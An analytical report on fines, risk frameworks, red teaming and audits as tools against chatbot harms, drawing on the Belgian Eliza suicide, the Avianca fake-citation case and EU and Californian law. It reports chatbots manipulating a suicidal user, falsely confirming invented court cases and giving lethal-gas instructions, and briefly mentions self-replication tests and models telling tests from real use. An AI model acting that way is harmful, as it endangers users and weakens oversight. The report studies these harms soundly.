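# Fines, Risk Management Frameworks, Red Teaming and Audits as Ways to Reduce Chatbot Harms

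## Chatbot harms and the tools meant to reduce them

A chatbot is a product that lets people converse with a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text to produce language. OpenAI released the best-known chatbot, ChatGPT, in November 2022, and competitors soon followed. Governments and companies try to limit the harm chatbots cause mainly through regulatory fines, risk management frameworks, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and audits. Companies also warn users directly, but these warnings are often very short.

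In *How Should Companies Communicate the Risks of Large Language Models to Users?*, published in June 2023, Cleaveland and Newman (2023) of the University of California, Berkeley, examined how these tools relate to the warnings. They started from three recent events: a death in Belgium, invented court cases in New York and a leak of ChatGPT users' data. The events involve different kinds of harm, and the fuller record of the first two is more complicated than the article's account.

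### Three cases, three kinds of harm

A Belgian father of two, in his thirties, died by suicide after six weeks of intense conversation with "Eliza", a character on the Chai app that ran on the open-source language model GPT-J. His widow gave her account to a newspaper, and La Libre's *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza* (2023) quotes from the saved chats. The chatbot almost never contradicted him. Its messages claimed that he loved it more than his wife and that he and the chatbot would live together in paradise. Belga News Agency's *'We will live as one in heaven'* reports that the chatbot did not try to dissuade him when he shared suicidal thoughts, and that its maker later added a message directing people with such thoughts to prevention services.

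Cleaveland and Newman write that the chatbot said he should go through with it. In the extracts in La Libre, however, it gives no outright instruction. In the last exchange, it asks why he had not acted sooner and whether he still wants to join it. The widow is convinced that he would be alive without Eliza, and his psychiatrist agrees. Their testimony deserves weight, but it cannot settle the cause of his death. His anxiety about the climate had been growing for about two years, and his wife had urged him to go to an emergency department well before he found the app. It is easier to establish that the commercial product lacked a safeguard, because it continued the conversation after he described his suicidal thoughts.

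The harm here is emotional manipulation, meaning output that exploits a person's attachment or distress in a way that harms them, whether or not anyone intended it. US Attorneys General later wrote to 13 companies, including Chai AI, about what they call sycophancy, a model's single-minded pursuit of human approval, which contributes to this manipulation.

The New York case involved false information. Steven Schwartz, a lawyer, was working on the claim of an airline passenger whose knee was hit by a serving cart. His firm's research service gave him little access to federal cases, so he used ChatGPT, which he thought was "like a super search engine". It gave him six court decisions that do not exist. When he asked whether one of them was real, ChatGPT said it was.

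Cleaveland and Newman present that question as an attempt to verify the cases. Two weeks after their article appeared, Judge Castel took a harsher view. In *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023), he found that Schwartz had given shifting accounts of the exchange, first implying that ChatGPT had reassured him and then that he had asked only once he was suspicious. Schwartz had also looked for one of the decisions elsewhere, failed to find it and kept silent. Castel found bad faith and imposed a joint penalty of $5,000 on Schwartz, a colleague and their firm (*Mata v. Avianca, Inc*, Castel, 2023).

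Specialists call confident false output "hallucination". Overreliance means accepting a chatbot's wrong answer when it could have been checked. OpenAI discussed both problems in its March 2023 *GPT-4 System Card*, a technical document on the model's tested abilities, faults and safeguards. OpenAI wrote that hallucinations can become more dangerous as a model becomes more truthful, because people who find it right on familiar subjects stop checking it on unfamiliar ones.

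Courts have met the problem many times since. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported that it held 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them written that year. The vendor Vaquill (2026) reports that the total had reached 2,184 by 10 October 2026. These counts are not error rates, because they rise when more people use chatbots or judges look harder, and they leave out mistakes caught before filing. Ordinary users also complain about reliability. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) sorted Reddit discussions of seven chatbots by the risk categories of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and reliability came up most often.

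On 20 March 2023 OpenAI took ChatGPT offline because a privacy and security failure had let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI traced the fault to an open-source library that its servers used to fetch stored user data. If a request stopped halfway, the reply could stay in a shared connection and go to the next person whose request used it. During a nine-hour window the fault may also have exposed payment-related details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers then active, including names, addresses and the last four digits of card numbers. It did not expose full card numbers, and OpenAI believed that very few people's data had reached a stranger. Italy's data protection authority cited the leak when it acted against ChatGPT at the end of that month.

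Researchers had foreseen much of this. About a year before ChatGPT appeared, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) sorted 21 risks into six areas in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, including bad legal advice and conversational systems so human-like that people overestimate them and use them unsafely. The March leak fits this scheme less well. The paper's privacy risks concern models that reveal or infer personal facts, but the leak came from a fault in conventional server software that could have occurred in a product without a language model.

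Other harms recur in the evidence. Harmful assistance is output that helps or encourages people to hurt themselves or others. For example, *AI Turns Deadly* describes a recipe bot that gave instructions for making a lethal gas. Sexual images made by a chatbot are a harm when they depict a child, or a real person without consent. Bias is output that demeans some social groups or serves them worse than others. OpenAI found that the released version of GPT-4 still reinforced stereotypes.

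### The four tools

A regulatory fine is a financial penalty that a public authority, or a court at its request, imposes for breaking a legal duty. It usually comes late in a product's life, because the authority first has to suspect a breach, investigate it and prove it. The process leads to a payment and usually a decision that other companies can read. Compensation for victims is separate and is called damages. The $5,000 penalty in the Avianca case was not a regulatory fine on a chatbot company, because the court acted on its own initiative and the people who paid were ChatGPT users.

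A risk management framework is a written procedure for identifying, measuring and reducing risks and assigning responsibility for them. Standards bodies such as NIST publish general templates, but the company that builds or deploys the chatbot has to apply one, ideally from the first design until it retires the product. The company records which risks it found, how serious it thinks they are, what it did about them and who is responsible for each. *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) offers a vocabulary for such records. A hazard is a possible source of harm, such as a swimming pool, and a harm is the bad outcome, such as a drowning. Risk combines the likelihood that the hazard leads to harm with how severe that harm would be. False output is a hazard whose risk depends on the setting. The risk may be high when someone asks about politics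 and low when someone wants help with a story. A company that turns a general model into a companion chatbot, designed to act as a friend or partner over many conversations, therefore needs to do a new assessment for the companion. Some developers also publish frontier safety frameworks for their most capable models. These usually focus on severe or catastrophic harm, so they wouldn't normally cover an invented court citation.

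Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system behave harmfully so that developers can find and fix the faults. Company staff or invited outsiders do this mostly before release, though it can continue for as long as the product changes. It produces examples of prompts that led to bad outputs, with some explanation of the weakness behind them. For GPT-4, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022 and eventually engaged more than 50. They tested the model in rounds, trying again after developers had added safeguards. What a red team finds depends on who is in it, and OpenAI acknowledged that its experts typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries and that its choice of experts probably influenced what they looked for.

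An audit is a structured check of a system or organisation against stated criteria, ending in a finding. A company's own staff, an outside firm it hires, or researchers working without its consent can carry it out. Audits can take place before release, at intervals afterwards, or when a business is deciding whether to adopt someone else's model. An auditor reports whether the system meets a standard set beforehand, while a red team looks for any failure it can provoke. Testing by outsiders is therefore not necessarily an audit. The Alignment Research Center, a research organisation, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources, and found it ineffective at this. But the centre tested versions earlier than the final one, and OpenAI called the result preliminary and said further experiments were needed.

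### Risk communication and the two documents

Risk communication means telling users what can go wrong in a form that lets them decide and act. A warning is a short message about error, danger or the non-human nature of the chatbot, and many warnings do not give users enough information to do that. After the recipe bot produced its lethal instructions, it began adding a disclaimer that users must apply their own judgment. The disclaimer did not name any danger, so it would not have helped a cook who did not already recognise the mixture as poisonous. The US National Eating Disorder Association instead withdrew its chatbot after it told a user with anorexia to continue losing weight, according to *AI Turns Deadly*.

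Cleaveland and Newman base their argument about communication on a contrast between two OpenAI texts, the system card for GPT-4 and ChatGPT's opening screen. GPT-4 then powered the paid version of ChatGPT. Its 60-page card covers twelve risk areas, from hallucination and privacy to weapons and economic effects, and in it OpenAI concedes that its safeguards "are limited and remain brittle in some cases". The opening screen listed only three limitations: ChatGPT might "occasionally" produce incorrect information, might "occasionally" produce harmful or biased content, and had limited knowledge of the world after 2021. Cleaveland and Newman credit OpenAI for publishing the card but judge it unlikely to be relevant to an average user.

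The contrast holds, except for their claim that ChatGPT's screen mentioned no other risks. OpenAI had used fuller notices for the free research preview. Screenshots in *Appendix 2*, a collection of ChatGPT disclaimers, show requests not to share sensitive information, a statement that trainers might review conversations and a line that the system "is not intended to give advice". Users could not have learned from these notices that ChatGPT could invent a court decision, complete with judges and a docket number.

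The gap is harder to excuse because OpenAI, in the card, urged developers who build on its models to give end users detailed documentation of capabilities and limitations, and to tell them to evaluate outputs critically. OpenAI gave users of its own product, ChatGPT, three lines. A longer card would probably not have helped them, since such documents serve specialists. De, Lima and Zou (2026) go further, arguing from a critical reading of AI companies' public statements on safety that these texts strengthen the companies' own legitimacy.

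### The claim and what it leaves open

Cleaveland and Newman write that regulatory fines, risk management frameworks, red teaming, auditing, funding for specific problems and "other mechanisms" "are all important", but that "in the meantime, real risks to everyday users remain." They present no evidence that any of these tools reduces harm, and they do not propose warnings as a replacement for them. The phrase "in the meantime" suggests that the tools will eventually address these risks and that users need help until then.

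Evidence is still needed on whether these tools reduce the number of people chatbots hurt, and whether warnings can prevent the harms that the tools do not. The three cases are mixed on warnings. Schwartz testified that he would never have filed the decisions had he known that ChatGPT could make them up, which suggests that a plainer notice might have helped. Yet he stood by them after opposing counsel had reported finding no trace of them. No warning would have stopped a software fault from exposing a subscriber's address. The Belgian man had told his wife that Eliza was a chatbot, so he knew this without a warning.

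## Theory: how each tool should work and what it needs from the others

Most of the theory behind these tools is older than chatbots. Economists and lawyers developed it for burglary, meat plants, chemical works and consumer loans. It gives fairly definite reasons why each tool tends to fail when used alone.

### Fines and the gain from a breach

The usual argument for fines comes from an essay that the economist Gary Becker first published in 1968. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people break the law when they expect to do better that way than by putting the same time and resources into something else. He wrote the expected benefit of an offence as

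EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

Here Y is the income from the offence, p is the probability of conviction, f is the punishment expressed in money, and U is a function that turns money into satisfaction. For a firm that cares only about its average profit, U is not needed, and the expected profit is Y − p × f. The offence therefore pays whenever Y is larger than p × f.

Becker's p covers everything up to conviction. A company can also challenge a fine in court, and the court may annul it, as happened to one fine in Italy. If p is now the chance that the authority fines the company, a the chance of annulment, F the size of the fine and g the company's gain from the breach, the fine deters when

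p × (1 − a) × F > g

Suppose a company would gain €50 million by releasing a companion chatbot without a safeguard that the law requires. A fixed fine of €15 million can't deter it, because the company would still come out €35 million ahead even if the fine were certain and no court annulled it. If the fine is instead 3% of annual turnover and the company turns over €10 billion, the fine is €300 million. That fine deters if the probability that it is imposed and not annulled is more than one sixth. If courts annul half of all fines, the probability of being fined has to be more than one third.

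A government would need an implausibly high ceiling on fines to make up for very weak detection. If the authority catches only 2% of such breaches and courts annul half the fines, F has to exceed €5 billion, which is half the company's turnover. Becker argued that governments are still drawn to this approach because catching offenders takes police and courts, whereas a larger fine costs society almost nothing, since the money only changes hands. He used the same reasoning to explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished harshly and convicted rarely. But he also mentions that judges and juries may become unwilling to convict when punishments are harsh. For a chatbot company, this would mean that raising F also raises a, which removes some of the extra deterrence.

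When Becker was writing, people with experience of the courts often said that certainty of punishment matters more than severity. In his model, that is true only for offenders who like risk. A company that dislikes risk would respond more to the size of a fine than to the chance of having to pay it, and a risk-neutral company would respond only to the size multiplied by the chance. The data he cites in favour of certainty cover seven serious crimes such as robbery and car theft, so they are weak evidence about how a company's board would behave. Becker wanted governments to minimise the total of the harm, the cost of enforcement and the cost of punishment, which means tolerating some breaches.

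The model's larger weakness is that it assumes a company knows it is about to break the law. Coglianese and Nash, in *Using Public Law to Shape Private Organizations*, describe this view of firms as rational "black boxes" that react to penalties, and contrast it with regulation aimed at firms' internal management. An OECD paper lists several causes of non-compliance besides failed deterrence, including firms that do not understand the law or have stopped believing in it. Chatbots make ignorance more likely. Friedl and Nicholas (2024), in *Regulating Large Language Models*, summarised a 2023 roundtable of 27 scholars and digital rights advocates. Most participants agreed that developers and regulators both lack information about these systems, and that people can often discover a harmful response only by interacting with the chatbot. A fine cannot deter a company from a fault that nobody there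 has noticed, but it can give the company a reason to look for faults.

### Why regulators ask for plans

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) describes three ways a regulator can intervene. The regulator can limit the harm itself, which works if it can measure the harm cheaply. It can prescribe a technology, which works if firms are similar and their methods change slowly. Where neither condition holds, it can require each firm to study its own risks and plan for them, an approach called management-based regulation. A risk management framework is an example of this approach when the law requires a company to have one.

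Their main example is food. American meat inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which does not reveal microbes, and laboratory results sometimes arrive after the meat has shipped. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture therefore issued rules that make each plant find the hazards in its own process, choose the points where it can control them, set a limit for each point and record whether it stays within the limit. If it doesn't, the plant has to correct the cause. The government does not dictate the limits or the equipment, because plants differ too much and their managers know far better than an inspector where a production line is likely to go wrong.

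Chatbots fit the description quite well. A regulator cannot read every conversation, the products range from legal search to simulated romance, and companies often change the underlying models. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) therefore calls fixed regulatory barriers unrealistic for AI and recommends the management-based approach. It compares this approach to a leash and stresses that a leash protects other people only while somebody holds it.

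Food safety regulation shows what happens when oversight is loose. Coglianese and Lazer report that the Food and Drug Administration could inspect fish processors only once a year and usually examined a single product line. In about half of the visits that line was not running, so the inspector could only read the paperwork. The Department of Agriculture had staff in every meat plant, yet when it reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000–01, it found significant violations in 44 of them. In 42, the hazard analysis was incomplete, meaning the planning itself was inadequate.

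The standard objection to frameworks is that firms produce documents and change little. Coglianese and Lazer accept that firms may "go through the motions", but they also identify a worse problem. A company's special knowledge lets it find hazards that no inspector would spot, so it can also leave those hazards out of the plan with little risk of being caught, particularly when they are expensive to fix.

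A company may even choose not to study its own operations, because the findings could lead a regulator to impose costs on it. Coglianese and Lazer give the example of a firm that thinks a study has a 10% chance of revealing a change worth $1 million to it. The firm will carry out the study if it costs less than $100,000. But suppose there is also a 10% chance that the study reveals a measure that helps only the public, and that the regulator then forces the firm to spend $2 million on it. The study's expected value is now minus $100,000, even before the cost of the study itself, so the firm won't carry it out. Red teaming is a study of this kind, so a law that punishes companies for known faults and requires nothing of companies that never searched rewards those that test least.

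Coglianese and Lazer propose two penalties, one for failing to plan and another for failing to carry out the plan. Becker's condition applies to each, so both have to be large enough in expectation. A regulator needs these penalties less when the company profits from what it discovers while planning. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals required only plans, but about 80% of the facilities in one survey reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified, because the law was designed to turn up changes that saved them money. Reducing hallucination may also be partly in a company's financial interest, since a participant in the roundtable that Friedl and Nicholas describe pointed out that truthful models are easier to sell to businesses. But a companion chatbot that encourages a lonely user to log off may well cost its maker money, and in that case a duty to plan would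 achieve little without a duty to act.

The food rules may have worked despite poor compliance. After they took effect, the share of meat samples with salmonella fell by roughly 10 to 60%, depending on the product, and the combined incidence of seven bacterial infections fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge that these before-and-after comparisons do not control for other causes. The declines could mean that even a badly kept plan makes people somewhat more careful, but they could equally mean that food was getting safer for unrelated reasons.

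### The enforcement pyramid

Even if expected penalties have to be large, a regulator can try persuasion before fines. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive regulation*, proposed this sequence as an enforcement pyramid. The regulator starts at the wide base, where it explains the rule and tries to persuade the company to comply, and moves up only if the company does not cooperate. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation in practice* (2020) lists the higher levels as warning letters or civil penalties, then criminal penalties or the loss of a licence.

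Braithwaite's reason for starting gently, quoted in Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (2)* (2020), is that punishment and persuasion each sometimes work and sometimes backfire. A regulator rarely knows in advance whether a company is careless, confused or cynical. If it starts gently, it can find out without losing much, and it avoids antagonising a company that would have fixed the fault anyway.

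The threat of the upper levels makes companies comply at the lower ones. A company that cares only about profit will ignore a letter asking for a €5 million repair if the regulator can do nothing more. But if refusal brings a 50% chance of a €40 million penalty, refusal costs €20 million on average, so the company makes the repair and the regulator gets it for the cost of a letter. In Becker's terms, the letter also raises p, because the regulator now knows about this fault and will check on it.

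*Responsive regulation* lists recent publications that Braithwaite takes to show that the approach works, including a 2016 systematic review of corporate crime deterrence by Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues. But the pyramid assumes conditions that chatbot regulation may not meet. The regulator must have noticed the problem and have time to respond in stages. The Belgian man's conversations with Eliza lasted six weeks, which would give a regulator little time to exchange letters with the company. The company must also believe that the regulator would use the top level of the pyramid. A small app can close and reopen under another name. A large developer might reasonably doubt the threat, because withdrawing a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people use for work would hurt many of the people the regulator wants to protect.

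### How the tools depend on one another

An example shows how the tools depend on each other. Suppose a company is about to release a companion chatbot. In its risk management framework, it records that some users will be suicidal, rates the likelihood and severity of the risk, and makes one manager responsible for it. The red team therefore plays such a user and finds that the chatbot stops recommending help once a conversation becomes very long. The manager adds this finding to the framework and must decide whether to repair the fault, delay the release or accept the risk. Some months later, an auditor asks to see the finding, the decision and proof that the repair works. If the manager did nothing, the auditor's report gives a regulator evidence for a fine. The company tells users about the residual risk, which is any danger it could not remove.

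Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, set out a similar chain for the most capable models. They want developers to assess risks before release, let outside experts examine the model, use the results to decide whether and how to release it, and repeat the assessment when new information arrives. They think self-regulation is unlikely to be enough and suggest, among other options, an authority that can identify and punish non-compliance. This conclusion is notable because the paper's contributors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, although not every contributor endorses every claim. The paper is about severe threats to public safety, but its contributors say versions of the same standards could apply to existing models and a wider range of risks.

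If any one of these tools is missing, the others lose much of their value. Without red teaming, the company fills its framework with guesses. Without a framework, the red team has no agreed priorities, and the auditor has nothing to compare the company's conduct with. Without an audit, red teaming can produce a long list of faults that nobody fixes. Fines depend heavily on audits because audits raise p, the chance of a fine. In the example of the €300 million fine, with half of fines annulled, a 40% chance of a fine deters the company but a 10% chance does not.

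Audits also need protection from the company's financial influence. Coglianese and Lazer warn that private auditors probably have an incentive to please the clients who pay them, and that the regulator then has to supervise both the company and its auditor. The regulator can reduce this problem by punishing negligent auditors, but it needs enough staff to recheck at least some of their work.

The tools can also work against each other. A regulator would use a company's careful framework and thorough red-team report to prove that the company knew about a fault. Companies faced the same problem with environmental audits, and governments responded by promising that they would generally not use the audit documents in enforcement. Such a promise encourages candour but gives up some of the best evidence for a fine. A regulator can reduce this conflict, but not remove it, by fining a company more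 for failing to search for faults than for finding one and reporting it promptly.

### Defence in depth

None of these methods is reliable by itself, so advocates often recommend defence in depth, which means combining several imperfect safeguards so that one may catch what another misses. Suppose a company reviews its design, employs a red team, commissions an audit and monitors the chatbot after release, and each check misses 30% of faults. If the misses are independent, about 0.8% of faults get past all four (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3).

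This result depends almost entirely on the assumption that the checks miss faults independently. Suppose that 10% of faults are in areas that none of the checks covers. All of those get through, along with 0.8% of the remaining 90%, for a total of about 10.7%. Varying these invented figures shows where improvement would have to come from.

| Assumption | Share of faults that all checks miss |
|---|---|
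| Four independent checks, each missing 30% | 0.8% |
| The same four checks, with 10% of faults outside all of them | 10.7% |
| A fifth check of the same quality, 10% still outside | 10.2% |
| Four checks, with only 5% of faults outside all of them | 5.8% |
| Four careless checks, each missing 60%, with 10% outside | 21.7% |

Adding a fifth check hardly reduces the total share of faults missed, while halving the share that every check misses nearly halves that total. These figures don't measure harm, and one missed fault in a feature that millions of teenagers use could do more harm than a hundred obscure ones.

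The tools are likely to share blind spots because they depend on one another. If a company leaves emotional manipulation out of its framework, the red team may never test for it, and an auditor who compares the company's work with the framework will find no problem. The people involved can share blind spots too, as OpenAI acknowledged about the experts it chose to test GPT-4.

The models themselves are another source. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report* that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could escape notice before release. Every check that relies on test results would share that weakness. Several products can also inherit a fault from one underlying model. The roundtable discussed this as "algorithmic monoculture", giving the example of a job applicant who faces the same bias at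 several employers because their hiring systems use the same model. Similarly, a person who gets bad medical advice from one chatbot and checks it with another may get the same bad advice again.

A company therefore gains most from checks that draw on different information. Some participants in Friedl and Nicholas's roundtable recommended using user complaints, which come from real conversations and don't depend on the company's list of expected risks. However, complaints arrive only after someone has encountered the fault.

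A fine affects how hard people try with the four checks, but it is not one of them because it catches no faults itself. If the prospect of a fine turns the careless company in the table into the careful one, the share of missed faults falls from 21.7% to 10.7%. With no shared blind spot, the same change in effort would cut it from 13% to 0.8%. A fine can therefore be very effective where the other tools are well designed, but it is a poor remedy for faults that nobody knows how to look for.

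The company also has to repair the faults that are found. If the four independent checks find 99.2% of faults and the company repairs only 80% of those, about 21% remain in the product. More red teaming would barely reduce this figure, but an audit of repairs, backed by a penalty, could reduce it a great deal.

### Handing the remaining risk to users

Some risk will remain after all this, and a company can pass it on to users by telling them about it. Laws that require companies to describe such risks are a form of mandated disclosure, which also includes loan terms, drug warnings and the forms patients sign before surgery.

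The case for disclosure is better than its reputation. Its best-known critics, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010), grant in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* that it addresses a real problem. People have to make complicated decisions about things they do not understand, usually while dealing with an expert whose interests differ from theirs. Information lets them choose for themselves, which matters because different people can weigh the same risk differently. Disclosure may also improve how companies behave. When Los Angeles County made restaurants display a hygiene grade in the window, customers seem to have noticed, and the restaurants became cleaner. Customers did not need to understand hygiene for this to work. Coglianese and Lazer add that gathering the information can make managers more aware of the harm their own organisation does.

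Ben-Shahar and Schneider, however, argue from a survey of research on many kinds of disclosure that it regularly fails to inform people or improve their decisions. They think the problem is inherent in the method. Lawmakers have to choose the right information, companies have to present it honestly, and readers have to notice it, understand it and apply it to a decision they may never have faced before. If any step fails, so does the disclosure. Each new scandal also adds another required sentence, until readers ignore all of them. This has happened with drug leaflets, where a long warning can also crowd out more useful advice, such as how to take the medicine.

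It is not entirely clear how far they mean this to go. Ben-Shahar (2014), in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, wrote that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". The 2010 article is less consistent. Its introduction treats failure as inherent in the technique, but its conclusion allows that some disclosures work, including the restaurant grades. The conclusion's weaker claim is easier to defend and still has consequences for chatbots. A hygiene grade is a single fact that arrives just before a simple choice. A chatbot's reliability differs from one question to the next, so no single grade could convey it. A user who knows that chatbots make mistakes in general, as Friedl and Nicholas note, may not know which mistakes to expect in the task at hand.

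Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that disclosure leaves an inexpert person to make the choice and bear the risk and responsibility for it. It helps educated and prosperous people most, because they have the time and skill to use the information, and it helps least the people who need it most. A lawyer warned that a chatbot makes mistakes can look up a citation in a database, but a thirteen-year-old, a person in a suicidal crisis or someone asking about a tenancy because they cannot afford a lawyer may have no practical way to act on the same warning. The company could often remove the fault once for everyone, with less effort than millions of users would need to check for it separately.

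A warning is therefore most defensible when the user can recognise the danger and easily avoid it, and when the company has already made the repairs it reasonably can. But warnings are so easy to add that companies and legislators may stop there. In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2015) suggest that lawmakers who have required a disclosure tend to regard the problem as solved, and urge them to ask instead which problems need a meaningful regulatory response. Disclosure can also weaken existing protections. American courts may refuse to enforce an oppressive contract term if the company hid it from the customer, but a company can rebut that claim by producing a signed disclosure form. If courts or regulators treated chatbot disclaimers the same way, a company with a prominent warning would be less likely to be penalised for the underlying fault, and so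 would have less reason to repair it.

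## Legal texts: how current laws combine the tools

Legislators have begun to write these tools into laws that apply to chatbots, but none of the laws compared here uses every tool against every kind of harm. Several of the most demanding duties do not take effect until 2027 or later.

### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the European Union's law on online intermediaries such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines. It sets the strictest rules for platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. At least once a year, a company running one of these services must assess the risks the service creates for society. It must also take reasonable measures against those risks and pay for a yearly independent audit of its compliance. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide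 annual turnover. In the earlier example, the company's turnover is €10 billion, so the maximum fine would be €600 million.

This is close to the chain recommended in theory, because the auditor's findings reach the authority that can impose the fine. However, the Act does not require red teaming, in which testers try to make the system misbehave. It only lists testing of algorithms among the measures a company might choose.

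On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine". It is the first generative AI service in this tier, which now has 28 members, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. The classification was not obvious, because search engines traditionally return links and ChatGPT composes an answer. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argues that regulators should look at the function a service performs. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) relies on the Act's definition of a search engine as a service that lets people search "in principle, all websites". ChatGPT gained that ability when OpenAI added web search. OpenAI declared 159.1 million monthly users of the search feature in the EU, more than three times the threshold.

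It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The Commission's announcement names the whole service, but Vermeulen and Lemoine write that the duties apply to its search function, which accounts for only part of its use. On their reading, the duties protect a lawyer who asks ChatGPT to find precedents on the web but might not protect a person who confides in it for six weeks without triggering a search. That would fit badly with the risks OpenAI has to assess. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* lists effects on minors and on users' physical and mental well-being, alongside illegal content, fundamental rights, elections and public security.

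As of early December 2026, these extra duties do not yet apply to OpenAI. The Commission gave it four months, "i.e. by January 2027", while PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) puts the deadline at the end of December. The first risk assessment is due when the four months end. The first audit may come up to a year after that, around January 2028, and the company then has three months to publish the audit report and the risk assessment results. Outsiders may therefore have to wait until spring 2028 to read either document.

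A companion app with ten million European users would have none of these obligations, no matter how dangerous it was. But the Act can cover a smaller chatbot if it is part of a designated platform, which is how the Commission could investigate Grok, the chatbot on the social network X.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates models separately from the products that companies build on them. Developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, have extra duties if the model is capable enough to create "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is this capable if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires these developers to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The evaluation must include documented adversarial testing, or red teaming, which the Act requires more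 explicitly than any other law compared here.

The Act leaves the method to a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Developers that sign agree to write a safety framework, test their models against it and, with some exceptions, bring in independent evaluators. Signing gives them a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Companies that do not sign must still show that they meet the duties in Article 55 some other way.

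Every signatory must examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The Code defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, which does not seem to cover the Belgian man's conversations with Eliza. A developer must also look for other systemic risks, but whether it includes emotional dependence depends heavily on its own judgment.

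Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers to design chatbot products so that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious to a reasonably observant person. This exception probably covers many well-known chatbots. Article 5 is stricter. Since February 2025, it has banned manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort a person's behaviour and cause significant harm, or are reasonably likely to, along with the exploitation of vulnerabilities such as age or disability.

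A company that breaks the duties on general-purpose models, or fails to tell people they are talking to a machine, risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a prohibited practice, the maximum is €35 million or 7%. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026, a year after their duties began.

If the Chai app had appeared under these rules, its maker would not have had to do adversarial testing, because GPT-J, the model behind Eliza, falls far below the computing threshold. The maker would have had to make clear that Eliza was a machine, which the man already knew. Of the other rules, only the ban on manipulation might have applied, and a regulator would have had to link the app's techniques to the harm after it had happened.

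### California on companion chatbots

California's SB 243 has been in force since 1 January 2026. *SB 1119* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a later bill, describes the duties SB 243 imposes. An operator must tell users that a companion chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. It must also have a protocol against content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and publish the protocol's details. The protocol must include referring users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm to a crisis line. Operators must also warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.

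If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI, take reasonable measures against sexual material, and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. The reminder must repeat that the chatbot is not human. From July 2027, operators must also report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. An injured person can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees.

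SB 243 regulates mostly through notices and one safety protocol, and it relies on injured users to sue. It does not require the operator to test whether the protocol still works in a long conversation. It would take experiments to find out whether a reminder after three hours has any effect.

A stricter approach failed in 2025, the same year SB 243 was signed. As first drafted, AB 1064 would have required risk assessments and audits before and after release for a broad range of AI systems that affect children, and created an independent oversight board. According to *AB 1064*, a fact sheet by the bill's sponsor, Common Sense Media, amendments removed these provisions and cut the projected cost from several million dollars to the low hundreds of thousands. The amended bill banned offering children a companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm, violence or sexual interaction.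 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed this narrower version but promised to work on another bill.

Common Sense Media then joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure on chatbots and children. Other child safety and civil society groups objected to the measure's content and to its bypassing the legislature, and the two sponsors halted it. Legislators built on its framework in SB 1119, also called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025. Newsom signed the bill on 10 September 2026.

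SB 1119 comes closest of the laws here to combining all the tools. From 1 July 2027, an operator that lets children use a companion chatbot must complete a risk assessment before releasing a new or substantially changed version. The operator must consider foreseeable physical and financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious intrusions on privacy, and unlawful discrimination, then take reasonable measures against the risks it finds and document them. The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires the operator to describe its tests and to justify relying only on public benchmarks. The text does not mention red teaming. Because it requires a summary of "any evaluation" of each harm, an operator that tested little might argue that it had little to summarise.

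The law also prescribes parts of the design. By default, the operator must turn off push notifications and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, and limit children to one hour at a stretch and two hours a day. The operator can turn memory on by default for users aged 16 and over if it has effective safeguards. It must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from simulating romantic interest, claiming emotions, flattering the child excessively or discouraging breaks. It must also periodically remind the child that the chatbot is AI, but the limits work even if the child ignores these reminders.

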